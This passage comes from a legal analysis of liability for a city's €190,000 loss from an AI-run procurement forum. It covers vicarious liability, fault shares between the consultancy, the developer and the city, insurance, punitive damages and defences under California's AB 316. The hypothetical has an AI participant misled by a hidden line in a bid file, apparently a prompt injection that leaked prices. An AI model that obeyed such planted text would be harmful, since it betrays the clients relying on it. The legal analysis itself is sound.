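American employers use a similar argument to keep evidence of poor hiring or supervision out of court. They accept liability for an employee's wrong, then argue that direct claims against them have become redundant. A *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) filed in Arizona cites an article by J. J. Burns on how employers "immunize themselves" in this way. The argument has some merit, since evidence of an employer's other failings might prejudice a jury without affecting the claimant's loss.

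Vicarious liability works less well for an AI forum than for an employer whose driver is negligent, because a model, unlike a driver, can't commit a legal wrong for which the consultancy could answer. Unless the consultancy guaranteed the result or is liable for the analyst's own mistake, the city has to identify something careless in how the consultancy chose, ran or checked the forum. If the models were good but an alarm was ignored, the failure to act may be the only fault the city can identify.

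Separate faults also affect how defendants share the loss. In these hypothetical divisions of the city's €190,000 loss, the developer is partly at fault because it sold a model it knew was easily misled, and the city is partly at fault because its officials did not read the transcript.

| | Consultancy | Developer | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have noticed a problem during the forum | 40%, or €76,000 | 40%, or €76,000 | 20%, or €38,000 |
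| The consultancy ignored an alarm | 70%, or €133,000 | 15%, or €28,500 | 15%, or €28,500 |

A court would not calculate the shares mechanically, but the alarm would give the developer a strong reason to seek a larger contribution from the consultancy. If the faults caused different losses, as with the prices leaked in round 1, the court might also divide each loss separately.

Insurance may depend on the type of fault, because professional liability policies commonly cover negligence and exclude deliberate wrongdoing. An insurer would struggle to call a poor choice of models deliberate, but it would have a better argument if managers had told staff to ignore alarms to meet a deadline. The date of the fault can also matter if the consultancy changed insurers between choosing the models and running the forum.

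Punitive damages, which some American courts award for especially bad conduct, are another reason to distinguish the faults. A single careless choice rarely justifies them, but consciously disregarding a known danger might. The majority in *Hydrolevel* noted that most American courts had allowed punitive damages against companies for their agents' acts even if the company hadn't approved them, while the Restatement of the time was stricter. Under a strict rule, evidence that senior managers knew about the alarm could decide the matter. The analyst's unsupported guess that an alarm was false would probably not be enough.

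### Which defences survive the alarm

The consultancy may say that it only gave advice and that the officials made the final decision. ASME's codes were advisory too, and it had labelled the damaging letter an "unofficial communication", but neither fact protected it. Customers took the letter seriously because of ASME's reputation, and 46 American states had adopted its boiler code. A small consultancy running a clearly labelled trial has a better argument, because the city might have had no good reason to rely on the result.

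The officials' decision matters more if they knew the relevant facts when they made it. If the consultancy had told them about the alarm and they had signed anyway, a court might find that their choice caused most or all of the loss. In the example, the consultancy kept the alarm to itself, so the officials could not consider it. They may still share the blame if the transcript contained an obvious error. A human signature proves little about how much anyone checked, as the ASME employee's signature on the letter showed.

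Unforeseeability is a better defence to careless selection than to an ignored alarm. As described earlier, Abungu argues that the particular errors of AI agents can be almost impossible to predict. The consultancy could say this about participant 3's errors before the forum opened. After round 2, however, it had a sign that something was wrong. The city didn't need to show that anyone could have predicted the exact line in bid B's file. The strength of the defence depends on what the alarm revealed. A bare score that is wrong four times out of five gives less notice than a message that quotes the hidden line, but the consultancy should still check it.

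The consultancy could also point out that the city lost only money. The consultancy's contractual promise to monitor the forum largely avoids this defence, and a client with such a promise would normally sue on the contract first. Someone without a contract would find it harder to sue. Beaumont's *NY Court Expands Employer Liability for Economic Harm Due to Negligent Supervision* discusses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court revived a negligent supervision claim arising from a fraud. Beaumont explains that such claims had mainly involved injury or property damage, so the decision makes purely financial claims more realistic in that state. The ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not establish that the employer was liable.

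Other financial claims have failed. In *Barry Belmont v. MB Investment Partners, Inc* (2013), an investment adviser's employee ran a Ponzi scheme outside his job, through a hedge fund. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the investors' negligent supervision claim against the firm but sent securities fraud and consumer protection claims back for further proceedings, according to a summary by Justia. Because a supervision claim can fail even when the same events support another claim, the city has good reason to plead its contract, the careless recommendation and the ignored alarm separately.

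Finally, the consultancy may blame the developer or the model itself. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars one version of this defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section, enacted by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

The section removes a defence without creating a duty to monitor or halt. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In California, the consultancy could therefore argue that no reasonable check would have found the hidden line, or that the developer had concealed a known weakness in its model. The duty to take care comes from older law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025), the Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary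 care in managing their property.

Outside California, a consultancy can still try to argue that participant 3 acted autonomously. That argument would not answer the city's complaint about the alarm, because the analyst, not the model, decided to open round 3.
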